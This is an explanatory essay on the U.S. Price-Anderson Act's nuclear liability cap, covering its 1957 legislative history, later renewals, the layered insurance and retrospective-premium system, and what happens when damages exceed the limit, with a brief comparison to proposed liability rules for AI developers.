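# The Price-Anderson Act: Liability Limits and Who Accepts the Risk of Catastrophe

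## What the Price-Anderson Act does and why it raises a question of consent

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 U.S. federal law that determines who pays after an accident at a nuclear power plant. It requires plant owners to carry insurance, caps what they and their suppliers can owe for any one accident, and leaves Congress to deal with losses above the cap. The law is named after Representative Melvin Price of Illinois and Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a former insurance executive. Congress last extended it in 2024, through the end of 2065.

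### The problem of 1957

Before 1954 the federal government owned every American reactor and bore the cost of its own accidents. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and run reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Those companies would be liable for accidents at their reactors. Francis McCune of General Electric warned Congress in 1954 that the damage from a major accident could exceed the assets of any single contractor or insurer, as Mazuzan and Walker recount in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress did not address the problem that year, partly because the first private reactor was still years away.

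Ten insurance executives obtained security clearances, studied the AEC's records and reported in June 1955 that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be worse than any then known in industry. By May 1956 insurance companies had formed three pools that together could offer roughly $60 to $65 million of coverage per plant. No other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million. But the coverage was still small compared with the worst-case property damage, which a 1957 government study estimated at up to about $7 billion.

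Utilities and reactor makers said they would not go ahead on those terms. At a closed seminar held by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in March 1956, Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, said his company would build its reactor but would not put fuel in it until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Multinational Monitor (1986), an advocacy magazine, reports that a Westinghouse vice president testified that without protection from Congress there would not be even a test reactor.

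These statements should be discounted somewhat, because the people who made them were asking for the protection. A year earlier, Searing had told the same committee that the lack of insurance would not delay his plant, and Westinghouse had been among the companies content to wait while insurers studied the matter further. When the first version of the bill failed in the summer of 1956, industry representatives assured Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, that the delay would not hinder their reactor programs. Later that year they again said they could not bear the risk above their private insurance. Companies seem to have kept investing because they expected Congress to act. Congress never turned them down, so we don't know whether they would have held to their refusal.

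### Why a rare and enormous loss defeats ordinary liability

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them and collect money. It also gives firms a reason to be careful, since a trucking company that must pay for its crashes is more likely to fix its brakes. Usually the victim has to prove carelessness, but some dangerous activities carry strict liability, which means the defendant must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. A firm that blasts rock, for example, pays for a neighbor's cracked wall even if it took every precaution. Courts can also add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. For example, a jury might make a manufacturer that hid a known defect pay several times the injured buyer's losses.

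All of this assumes that the defendant can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages that a court could award. If a company with $500 million in assets, including the plant, has an accident that does $5 billion of harm, the victims collect an average of ten cents on the dollar. If the court pays claims in the order they arrive, the later claimants collect nothing. The American Nuclear Society, which supports nuclear power, defends the Act by pointing out that victims who have a right to sue may still be unable to collect.

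The incentive to take care shrinks in the same proportion. Suppose that this accident has a chance of 1 in 10,000 each year (the figures are invented, to show the mechanism). The expected harm is

$$\frac{\$5{,}000{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = \$500{,}000 \text{ a year},$$

but the company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is

$$\frac{\$500{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000} = \$50{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

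On these numbers, a safety device that removes the danger for $200,000 a year is worth far more to the neighborhood than it costs, but the company would lose money by buying it. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it removes the need to prove fault but does not give the company the money to pay for the harm. Punitive damages only add to a bill that the company already cannot pay.

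In principle, full insurance would close this gap. An insurer that covered the whole $5 billion at a fair price would charge about $500,000 a year plus its costs, and would cut the premium for an owner who installed the device. But a severe reactor accident was an uninsurable risk, one that private insurers will not cover in full because the possible loss is too large or too hard to estimate. Flood damage to houses on a low-lying coast is another example. Both reasons applied to reactors. The pools could promise only as much as their members were willing to put up, and the underwriters had no claims history from which to calculate a price. Mazuzan and Walker report that in February 1957 the underwriters quoted $250,000 a year for Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois, called the rate provisional, and promised to recalculate it in ten years and refund a large part of the premiums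 if there had been no sizable losses.

### How the Act answers the problem

The first two bills, both from March 1956, used different legal devices. Melvin Price proposed an indemnity, a promise to pay another party's liabilities. Under his bill, the AEC would have paid whatever a reactor's owner, designer or builder owed the public beyond their insurance. Representative Sterling Cole of New York proposed a liability limit, or cap, a legal maximum on the total damages payable for one accident. His limit was twice what the plant had cost to build, so the limit for a $50 million plant would have been $100 million.

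Unlimited indemnity protects the company while leaving people living nearby a full claim backed by the Treasury, whereas a cap protects the company by reducing their claim. The AEC's staff asked for unlimited indemnity, arguing that nobody could set a realistic figure and that a wrong one might not cover the public's losses. Congress instead provided $500 million of indemnity on top of private insurance and capped liability at the sum of the two.

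The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* currently requires the owner of a large power reactor to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell at reasonable cost. If an accident causes more damage than that insurance covers, the owners of all such reactors in the country pay into a shared fund. Their payment is called a retrospective premium because they owe it only after an accident at any covered reactor. The insurance and the fund together set the limit on the companies' liability, which is now more than $16 billion according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Courts cannot make the companies pay more. If losses exceed the limit, Congress has promised to review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly, but the promise does not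 specify an amount or a source of money.

The insurance requirement and the ceiling date from 1957. Congress added the shared fund in 1975, and it has since replaced the government's indemnity for large reactors. The promise to review an accident whose damage exceeds the ceiling also dates from 1975.

The law also relies on channeling, which means directing all liability or all payment for an accident to one party, usually the operator, whoever caused it. If a supplier's bad weld causes a release of radioactivity, the neighbors collect from the reactor owners' insurance and the shared fund, and the supplier keeps its assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must take on all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release, they must also give up most of their legal defenses, which makes their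 liability close to strict. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978), it counted in the law's favor that injured people need not prove fault and that they have an assured fund instead of a claim against a utility "whose resources might well be exhausted at an early stage."

### Who accepted the danger?

Nobody in the hearings of 1955 and 1956 claimed that reactors were perfectly safe. C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, testified that careful design and siting could reduce the probability of a serious accident but never bring it to zero. He was describing residual risk, the risk that remains after all required safety measures have been taken, such as the chance that an airliner will crash after passing every inspection. Risk acceptance is a decision by someone with the authority to let an activity proceed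 despite its residual risk. The AEC made such a decision each time it licensed a reactor. Rogers McCullough, who chaired its advisory committee on reactor safety, told Congress that engineering judgment would have to determine that the hazard was "acceptably low." The reasons he gave for the good safety record included competent design, skillful operation, adequate maintenance "and, I would like to add, a good deal of luck."

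So an agency was already accepting risk, one license at a time. The question is whether Congress, in passing the Price-Anderson Act, only decided who pays after an accident or also accepted the danger on behalf of the people an accident might kill or drive from their homes.

Chet Holifield of California, a member of the Joint Committee, filed a separate opinion on the bill in June 1956. He told his colleagues that an aye vote meant a willingness to gamble "not just with dollar liability" but with hundreds of thousands of lives in the cities near the reactors. He pointed out that the insurers, whom he considered hardheaded, had looked at the same reactors and declined to cover them in full. Holifield supported nuclear power and wanted the government to build reactors itself, faster and at isolated sites. He did not object to all nuclear risk, but he objected that protection from liability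 would let private companies take risks close to cities before anyone knew enough.

The Supreme Court saw the law differently. Chief Justice Burger's majority opinion in *Duke Power* called the ceiling "a classic example of an economic regulation," a way of distributing burdens and benefits, so the Court asked only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. But earlier in the opinion, when deciding whether people living near two planned plants in the Carolinas could sue, Burger accepted a trial court's finding that the plants would probably not be finished or run without the Act. That finding is hard to reconcile with his description of the law, because if the plants would not exist without the Act, then the Act helped create the danger as well as dividing up its cost. One reply is that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had stayed out. Burger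 set that aside as speculation that did not answer the case before him, since private companies did run the plants. The reply is stronger as an argument about what Congress chose in 1957, because Holifield's government-built reactors were a realistic alternative then.

The kind of risk also matters. Willis Gale, the chairman of Commonwealth Edison, asked Congress in 1956 why everyone should not share the risk through the federal government, since everyone stood to benefit from atomic power. Taxpayers can share the financial risk, but the chance of radiation exposure stays with whoever lives downwind, and compensation cannot undo a death.

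People rarely consent to the dangers of a nearby factory or nuclear plant. Tort law normally gives them a substitute for consent, the right to claim their whole loss, which forces the owner to take the harm into account. The Price-Anderson Act's liability ceiling removes part of that claim in the accidents where it would be largest. Homeowners cannot easily buy the missing protection, because property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, according to the Congressional Research Service. The anti-nuclear group NIRS concludes that government and industry shifted the uninsured risk onto the public. That is a fair description of losses above the ceiling, but a full claim against a bankrupt utility would have been worth little, so the Act took away less than the size of the uncovered loss suggests.

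The question has returned for companies that develop AI. Some proposals would limit what a developer owes after a catastrophe, or would add a government backstop, a public commitment to cover losses above what private insurance pays. Others would increase developers' liability or require them to carry insurance. As with a reactor accident in 1957, an AI accident or misuse may never happen, but it could cost more than the developer owns, and insurers have no claims record to work from. A difference in the law matters as much as this resemblance. Every power reactor needed a federal license, so the liability ceiling was never the only public decision about how much danger to allow. Where a legislature limits liability for an activity that needs no license, more of that decision depends on liability law.

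## What Congress knew and decided, from 1957 to the extension to 2065

In 1956, reactor companies demanded complete indemnity, which the AEC staff's proposal would have given them. That protection did not require a ceiling on what accident victims could collect. Congress added the ceiling, mainly because of the federal budget.

### How the committee arrived at $500 million

James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million figure, and neither of two accounts of how he chose it involves an estimate of damage. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he had no hard evidence of what a realistic number would be and picked $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, quotes an interview in which Ramey described a "cut it down the middle" compromise between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity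 and members of Congress who wanted none.

Senator Anderson readily accepted the $500 million figure. He doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check" for every reactor accident, and he warned that an industry unhappy with that amount "might end up being satisfied with nothing at all." According to Multinational Monitor, he said more bluntly that the sponsors picked $560 million (the indemnity plus private insurance) to avoid frightening the country or Congress to death. The magazine was paraphrasing him about thirty years later, so the wording is uncertain, but the substance agrees with the remarks Mazuzan and Walker quote.

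In May 1956 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, testified to the committee that if a reactor of 100,000 kilowatts released all its radioactive material after 100 days at full power, property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. He called his totals "pretty conservative." Anderson asked why, in that case, the AEC could not accept a top limit.

But Libby was using heat output, and a power plant turns only part of its reactor's heat into electricity. The AEC assumed four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. On June 13 its general manager, Kenneth Fields, wrote to the committee with new figures based on electrical output: up to $600 million of damage for a 100,000-kilowatt plant and up to $900 million for a 200,000-kilowatt plant. Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant was designed for 200,000 kilowatts and Consolidated Edison's Indian Point for 265,000. So before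 the committee reported its bill later that month, it had an official estimate that a plant already planned could do more property damage than $560 million would cover. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that the letter apparently had no effect on the committee's view of the limit.

The committee also had some reason to doubt that the matter was urgent. In January 1956 its own panel, led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney, reported that a lack of insurance could not delay any substantial private project for at least two to three years. The panel considered a federal insurance program a threat to private enterprise and a last resort. Two months later the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, released a report commissioned from Columbia University's Legislative Drafting Research Fund. In it, Arthur Murphy argued that the AEC's duties should include compensating the public for damage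 from the atomic energy program. Mazuzan and Walker credit this report with making protection of the public as important in the debate as protection of the industry. GAO, Congress's audit agency, likewise lists the Act's two objectives: to compensate the public after an accident and to remove a roadblock to private nuclear power.

The indemnity bill never reached a vote in 1956, mainly because Democrats treated it as part of a package with a bill directing the AEC to build prototype reactors itself. When the House sent the reactor bill back to committee by 203 votes to 191, the Democratic leadership declined to bring up the indemnity bill before Congress adjourned.

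### The Brookhaven study

The delay left time for better evidence. In July 1956 Anderson had asked the AEC for a thorough estimate of the damage a runaway reactor could do, and the agency gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The AEC officials who planned the study admitted that on many crucial points they could do "little more than make intelligent guesses" with existing data. The report, soon known by its document number, WASH-740, reached the commissioners on March 15, 1957, ten days before the hearings opened.

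Kenneth Downes and his colleagues at Brookhaven imagined a nuclear plant beside a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city. It would generate 100,000 to 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, about as much as the Dresden plant. They assumed it had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split. They calculated the harm from releases of different sizes, in dry and rainy weather, by day and by night, and for two sizes of particle.

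If the containment building held, they expected no injuries under the best conditions, and the public's losses would be the cost of evacuation and the temporary loss of the use of land. If the gases and iodine escaped with 1 percent of the strontium, 2 to 900 people would receive lethal exposure and 10 to 13,000 would be injured. If half of all the fission products escaped, deaths would range from none to 3,400, injuries from none to 43,000, and property damage from $500,000 to about $7 billion.

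The $7 billion that critics of the Act have quoted ever since is therefore the top of a very wide range, for the largest release in the least favorable weather that the team considered. The team also chose pessimistic values where it was very uncertain. But it warned that a rarer combination of bad conditions could do still more damage, and it refused to name an upper limit because it had no way to calculate one. The full $560 million would have paid 8 percent of the $7 billion, leaving nothing for deaths and injuries, which the $7 billion excludes.

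Downes and his colleagues called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low" but wrote that nobody knew how low, and that probably nobody ever would. Reactors had run without a catastrophe since 1942, but that record was too short to estimate the probability from. They could not multiply together the chances of separate failures either, because they did not know those chances. Some of the experts they asked refused to guess. A few guessed that the yearly chance of a major release outside the containment was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for each reactor, but Downes and his colleagues wrote that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

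They still used the guesses for one reassuring comparison. They took the most pessimistic estimate and supposed that 100 reactors were running and that each accident would kill 3,000 people:

$$100 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 3{,}000 = 3 \text{ deaths a year}.$$

This comes to about 1 chance in 50 million per person per year when spread over roughly 170 million Americans, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for death in a car accident. But the same assumptions also give a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a major release somewhere in the country, or about 4 percent over forty years. Congress was deciding how much money to have ready after an accident, so the chance of a release was more useful to it than the average risk to one person. Under the most optimistic guess, both chances are 10,000 times smaller, and the study gave Congress no basis for choosing among the guesses.

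The study supported the AEC's original argument against a limit, but the AEC had already dropped that argument. In June 1956 its commissioners had decided not to question the main features of the committee's bill, because further debate might delay it. Congress left the indemnity at $500 million. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, presented WASH-740 to the Joint Committee as a reason to pass the bill soon.

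### The hearings and the vote of 1957

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took testimony from March 25 to 27, 1957, and published it as *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957, 288 pages). The most forceful witness was Francis McCune of General Electric, which was building the Dresden plant. He said his company would stop work if the bill did not pass that session. All its civilian nuclear contracts contained clauses that would halt the work if liability protection was unavailable, and he expected no market for anyone without it. Representative James Van Zandt of Pennsylvania concluded that "this committee has the ball and we have to carry it."

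Contract clauses are better evidence than a speech, since General Electric had written them into its dealings with customers. They show that the company wanted the option to withdraw, but not that it would have used it, and it was still building Dresden when McCune testified.

Almost every witness supported the bill, except those from the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, which was already fighting an AEC permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit. Its attorney, Benjamin Sigal, argued that the government and the companies needed the insurance only to cover their own carelessness. He opposed any indemnity unless Congress also reformed how the AEC licensed reactors.

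Sigal got much of what he asked for. Anderson had written a separate bill after the AEC approved the Detroit reactor without publishing its safety advisers' report, and he persuaded the committee to add it to the indemnity bill. Anderson's provisions made the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body, required the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them to get the indemnity. The law therefore limited liability but also opened the danger of each plant to more public argument, which makes it hard to describe the law as purely a gift to the industry.

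Chet Holifield was again the only committee member to dissent. He cited the worst case in WASH-740 and warned that the government could be liable for several billion dollars. The bill promised only $500 million, so he presumably expected Congress to pay the rest once people had been hurt.

On July 1 Holifield and Melvin Price debated the bill in the House for two hours while the chamber struggled to keep a quorum. Holifield proposed an amendment barring the AEC from licensing any reactor on which its safety committee had reported adversely. The amendment failed overwhelmingly, and the bill passed on a voice vote. The Senate passed it on August 16, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 2. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* says the bill passed with "little controversy or discussion." Mazuzan and Walker attribute the indifference to other members' deference to the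 Joint Committee on atomic energy. Yet only three of the committee's own members had come to its last hearing on the 1956 bill.

The law gave the AEC ten years to sign indemnity agreements. Price's first bill, from March 1956, and the AEC's own draft had both set the same limit. The sponsors seem to have expected reactors to become ordinary insurable property. Insurance executives had told the AEC they would offer more coverage as knowledge of the hazards grew. In 1955 Earle Mills, president of the engineering company Foster Wheeler, had asked for government protection only until experience reduced the risk to "reasonable commercial dimensions."

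But the time limit applied only to new agreements. Johnson points out that a utility that got its license while the law was in force kept its protection as long as it remained a licensee. Letting the law expire would therefore have exposed only future plants to unlimited liability.

### The renewals before Three Mile Island

Congress first renewed the Act in 1965, two years before the deadline, and amended it in 1966. During 1964 and 1965 the AEC re-examined WASH-740, with larger plants expected. It told the Joint Committee only that the calculated damage "would not be less and under some circumstances would be substantially more" than in the earlier study. It did not release the working papers until 1973. The Senate passed the ten-year extension without debate, and the House approved it by 337 votes to 30.

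Holifield, who now chaired the Joint Committee, defended the law he had once opposed. According to Johnson, Holifield had come to believe that the industry had behaved responsibly since 1957 and that the law gave it no unfair advantage over other kinds of power. Congress amended the law in 1966 in response to David Cavers, a Harvard law professor who wanted defendants to waive their legal defenses after a large accident. The committee held separate hearings on his criticism, but the ceiling stayed at $560 million.

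In 1974 Congress passed a five-year extension of the act but reserved the right to cancel the extension if the final report of a new government study found the chance of a major reactor accident too high. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. President Ford vetoed the bill because it let Congress do so by a resolution that would not go to the president, which he considered unconstitutional.

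The final Rasmussen Report arrived in 1975. *Accidents and Bookies*, a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter* on the court challenge that followed, cites the report's forecast for a major accident at a small, 500-megawatt plant: 92 deaths, 200 injuries and $1.7 billion in damage. The deaths were far fewer than in WASH-740's worst case, but the damage was still about three times the ceiling. Congress found the report satisfactory and passed a ten-year extension with no such condition.

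In *H.R. 8631*, a White House memorandum with the agencies' comments attached, Cannon (1975) recommended that Ford sign the bill. The $560 million liability ceiling now consisted of $125 million in private insurance and $435 million from the government. The new law began to replace the government's share with retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor. At $5 million each, 87 reactors would cover the $435 million, and further reactors would raise the ceiling. Until then the ceiling stayed at its 1957 level, although consumer prices had nearly doubled.

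One of the attached letters shows how loosely officials handled the accident record. Robert Seamans, who ran the Energy Research and Development Administration, wrote that the industry had had a single accident, in 1961, with one death and a payment of $70,000. He may have meant the explosion at a government reactor in Idaho that January, which killed three men. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for a group of nuclear contractors, puts the settlements at $266,000. Both sums are small, but Seamans was offering the record as a reason to sign.

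Congress heard from opponents, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who testified in 1975. The law's defenders had said that it protected small suppliers. Critics such as Nader replied that it also protected General Electric and Westinghouse, which could afford to pay. Both houses still approved the extension by large majorities.

### Larger limits and longer terms

Congress considered the next renewal after two accidents. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The compensated losses were about $28 million, a twentieth of the original ceiling, so they never reached the limit. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Johnson cautions that the Chernobyl reactor's containment differed from that of any American commercial plant but resembled that of some government reactors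 used to make weapons material.

The Joint Committee no longer existed, and several committees now shared responsibility for the subject. They held hearings from 1984 onward, but Congress postponed a decision in October 1986, and the authority to cover new plants expired on August 1, 1987. A year later Congress passed a compromise that extended the law for fifteen years, to August 2002, and raised the limit for an accident at a power plant from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion.

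Congress mostly argued about how much protection to give and to whom. According to Brown, it chose to keep indemnifying government contractors even when they were guilty of gross negligence or willful misconduct, and it rejected a plan to let the government recover its payments from them. It added civil and criminal penalties instead. The Senate Energy Committee defended renewal by saying that without the Act, compensation would be "less predictable, less timely, and potentially inadequate." That is a good reason to keep the insurance and the shared fund, but it does not explain why the law should also stop victims from collecting more from a company that still has assets.

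The next renewal took longer still. The authority to cover new commercial plants lapsed for more than six months from August 2002 and again from the end of 2003 until August 2005. In between, Congress passed a one-year extension as part of a general spending law. It then renewed the Act for another twenty years, to the end of 2025, in a large energy bill. That bill also set the limit for accidents involving Energy Department contractors at $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. The House again tried and failed to hold contractors accountable for their misconduct. Brown describes a long dispute involving six committees, but the only challenge he reports is about contractors' accountability. That may reflect his subject and his clients as well as the debate.

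By 2021 utilities were building only two new reactors in the United States, so the approaching deadline mattered more to the Energy Department's contractors than to utilities. Their contracts usually last no more than five years, and each new one needs legal authority that is still in force. Before the 1988 and 2005 renewals, contractors had told Congress that they would refuse the work without liability protection, much as General Electric had in 1957.

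The latest extension, in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 (Public Law 118-42), became law in March 2024 and moved Price-Anderson's expiry date from December 31, 2025 to December 31, 2065. Congress had far more evidence about accidents than in 1957, including the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The 2005 law had also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department to report by the end of 2021 on whether to continue or change Price-Anderson. But the extension was part of a package that funded several federal departments, so a member's vote for it is weak evidence of what that member thought about nuclear liability.

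### Repeated choice or habit?

Congress arguably chose deliberately to keep the law, rather than renewing it through inattention. In 1974 it tried to make renewal depend on a safety study. It shifted the cost from taxpayers to reactor owners in 1975 and raised the liability limit tenfold in 1988. It also ordered the agencies to report before the later deadlines, and its committees considered and rejected specific changes.

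The evidence that Congress acted out of habit is strongest for the liability ceiling. In 1965 the Senate extended the law without debate, after the AEC had told the Joint Committee that an accident could do more damage than anyone had estimated in 1957. The sponsors had originally wanted a short term because they expected experience to make reactors insurable, but that reason gradually dropped out of the discussion. Insurers offered more coverage, but never enough for the worst case, and Congress responded by creating a permanent system to deal with the shortfall. The terms also grew from ten years to fifteen, then twenty, then forty.

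The lapses did not test the industry's claim that it would not build without a liability limit, because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors for other reasons, including their cost, and nobody was waiting to start a plant. Existing plants stayed under the limit throughout, so a member of Congress who disliked it gained little by letting the law expire.

Congress repeatedly decided how much money should be available and who should provide it. It reconsidered whether to limit liability at all much less often, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s. It can still amend the law at any time, as it did in 1966, but no expiry date will force it to review the law before 2065.

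## How the insurance layers work and what happens above the limit

The liability limit for a large power reactor equals the total insurance that reactor owners must provide, so it changes when insurers offer more coverage, when the regulator adjusts for inflation, and when reactors open or close. In 2025 it was about $16.3 billion. A large reactor is one that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, as every commercial reactor running in the United States in 2025 could.

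### The first $500 million

The owner of a large nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. Reactors at the same site share that $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of U.S. insurance and reinsurance companies, is the only seller of this insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites. The policy pays for injury, illness, death, property damage and the living expenses of people who evacuate. It also covers accidents that result from sabotage or happen while fuel is on its way to or from the plant.

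Because the law requires owners to buy as much coverage as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, the pool effectively sets the amount. In July 2023 the pool told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it would raise its maximum coverage from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, and the commission changed its requirement to match. The pool had last raised the figure in 2017, and it has no set schedule for increases.

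No American nuclear accident has led to claims exceeding this first layer, so the rest of the system has never been used. Even Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal expenses, which was around half of the $140 million then available.

### The shared fund and the surcharge

Once claims exceed $500 million, or seem likely to, the owners of all covered reactors pay retrospective premiums into a shared fund, which is empty until an accident happens. They split the excess equally among the reactors, including the damaged one, up to about $158.0 million per reactor. If an accident did $2 billion of damage, the site's insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the remaining $1.5 billion, divided among 95 reactors, would come to about $15.8 million each.

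If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each owner owes up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. Under the U.S. Code, this surcharge goes toward victims' claims as well as legal costs, though Morgan Lewis' *NRC Updates Price Anderson Secondary Layer Protection* (2018), a law firm's note, describes it as an assessment for administrative costs. Legal costs also count against the liability limit, so any that a court approves reduce the money left for victims by the same amount. The court can approve them only if they are reasonable and the person requesting payment has litigated in good faith, without frivolous arguments or deliberate delay.

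The limit is therefore

$$L = P + N \times R,$$

where $P$ is the site's private insurance, $N$ is the number of covered reactors and $R$ is the most that an owner can owe for each one. In February 2025 the Congressional Research Service used 95 reactors and $165.9 million per reactor, including the surcharge:

$$\$500 \text{ million} + 95 \times \$165.9 \text{ million} \approx \$16.3 \text{ billion}.$$

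Without the surcharge, the total is about $15.5 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still using the same premium and reactor count in July 2025.

The limit depends on how many reactors belong to the pool, not on how much harm a particular reactor could do, so it is the same for a plant near a large city as for one in open country. The 95 reactors in the pool were 94 in operation and Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which no longer runs but still belongs to the pool. Each reactor that leaves lowers the limit by $165.9 million. If ten left, the limit would fall to about $14.6 billion, and people living near the remaining plants would have less protection against the same danger.

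Inflation adjustments, by contrast, raise the limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must adjust the maximum premium for consumer prices at least once every five years, and last did so in *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023). Excluding the surcharge, the maximum premium rose from $95.8 million in the 2005 law to $131.1 million in 2018 and $158.0 million in 2023. If the commission keeps to this pattern, the next increase will come in 2028. The private insurance has no such adjustment and grows only when the pool decides to offer more.

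### How quickly the money arrives

An owner can pay its premium over several years and owes at most about $24.7 million per reactor per year. For 95 reactors, that comes to about $2.3 billion a year, and paying in full would take more than six years. The yearly limit protects owners from a sudden bill, but the Congressional Research Service points out that it could also slow payments to the public.

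The commission can lower a year's bill further if a second accident happens in the same calendar year, or if the bill would cause undue hardship for an owner of several reactors or its customers. It must collect the difference later, with interest.

Congress provided a way to pay victims sooner. If valid claims in any year exceed the money available, the commission must ask Congress for an advance or borrow from the Treasury, and the owners repay the money with interest through their later premiums. But the commission can borrow only as much as Congress has approved in an appropriations act, so prompt payment may require a vote in Congress even when claims are well below the limit.

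An owner might also be unable to pay. A severe accident could lead regulators to shut down similar reactors, leaving their owners with less income just as the premiums came due. The commission must set rules in advance to ensure that owners can pay, and it must guarantee the premiums if private money will not arrive in time. In return for a guarantee, it can demand a claim on the plant and its revenues, and the owner's consent to automatic revocation of its license. Congress funds the guarantee, so taxpayers bear the loss unless the commission recovers it from the owner who defaulted. The other owners do not make up the missing share.

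None of this money pays for cleaning up the damaged plant. Since Three Mile Island, the commission has required separate insurance for that, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

### A $100 billion accident

Suppose that a single reactor has an accident that does $100 billion of damage to the public. On the 2025 figures, and ignoring legal costs, the money would come from these sources:

| Source | Amount | Running total |
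|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums (95 × $158.0 million) | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| 5 percent surcharge (95 × $7.9 million) | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| No assigned source | $83.74 billion | $100 billion |

The companies would pay about $16 for every $100 of damage. An international treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, would add about $57 million from its member countries, or less than six cents per $100. The treaty matters more as a constraint on Congress. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the United States can belong to it without rewriting its liability law only if it keeps certain parts of the Price-Anderson system, including at least about $1.4 billion of coverage for an accident at a civilian plant.

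To keep the earliest claimants from taking all the money, an insurer or any other interested person can ask the federal district court where the accident happened to find that claims may exceed the limit. If it does, total payments cannot exceed 15 percent of the limit, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The site's insurance and the first year of premiums would together provide about $2.8 billion, so in the first year the 15 percent cap could hold back more money than the installment limit does.

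To release more, the court must find that the payments fit an approved plan for distributing the money or are unlikely to interfere with a later one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must propose a plan, and insurers and other interested people may propose their own. Each plan must divide the money among personal injuries, property damage and illnesses that may appear later, and set priorities among claimants where necessary. The U.S. Code requires "the most equitable allocation of available funds" but does not fix the shares, so the court decides which allocation is most equitable.

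The choice could make a large difference. Suppose the $100 billion consists of $80 billion in property damage, $10 billion in existing injuries and $10 billion in cancers that will appear over the following decades (the division is invented). If the court treats all claims alike, everyone collects about 16 percent of their claims, and the court must hold back about $1.6 billion for people who are not yet ill. A family that lost a $400,000 house would receive about $65,000. If the court instead pays half of every injury and illness claim, those claims take $10 billion. Property owners then share the remaining $6.26 billion and collect about 8 percent, so the same family would receive about $31,000.

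The reserve for later illness is hard to set because nobody knows how many people will become ill. After a severe release, people can sue within three years of learning of their illness and its cause, and Congress removed an older twenty-year cutoff in 1988. If the court holds back too little, patients who fall ill late will collect less than those who fell ill early, but holding back too much would make people who lost their homes wait years for money the court could have paid them at once.

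An accident that damages several reactors might have a higher limit. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion for simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, because it counts the shared fund once for each reactor. On that reading, the companies would cover almost half of a $100 billion loss. But the limit applies to each "nuclear incident," and if one earthquake or flood caused all three releases, the owners would have a strong reason to argue that they were a single incident.

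### What the President and Congress must do about the rest

When damage is likely to exceed the limit, the law first requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to survey the causes and extent of the damage and report to Congress, the courts and the public. The Commission may withhold only information that would seriously harm national defense.

Within 90 days of the court's finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one compensation plan. The plan or plans must provide "full and prompt compensation for all valid claims." The President must also recommend where to find the money and consider a broad range of sources, including taxes on part of the economy.

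The Senate has special rules for voting on such a plan. If the committee that receives the resolution has not acted after 20 days, any senator who favors the plan can move to take the resolution from the committee. Debate on the resolution is limited to ten hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it. But the Senate must pass the resolution within 60 days of session, or the plan fails under this procedure. The House has no matching rules, although a joint resolution must also pass there and normally needs the President's signature. The prescribed wording of the resolution only approves a numbered plan, so Congress would probably have to provide the money in a separate law.

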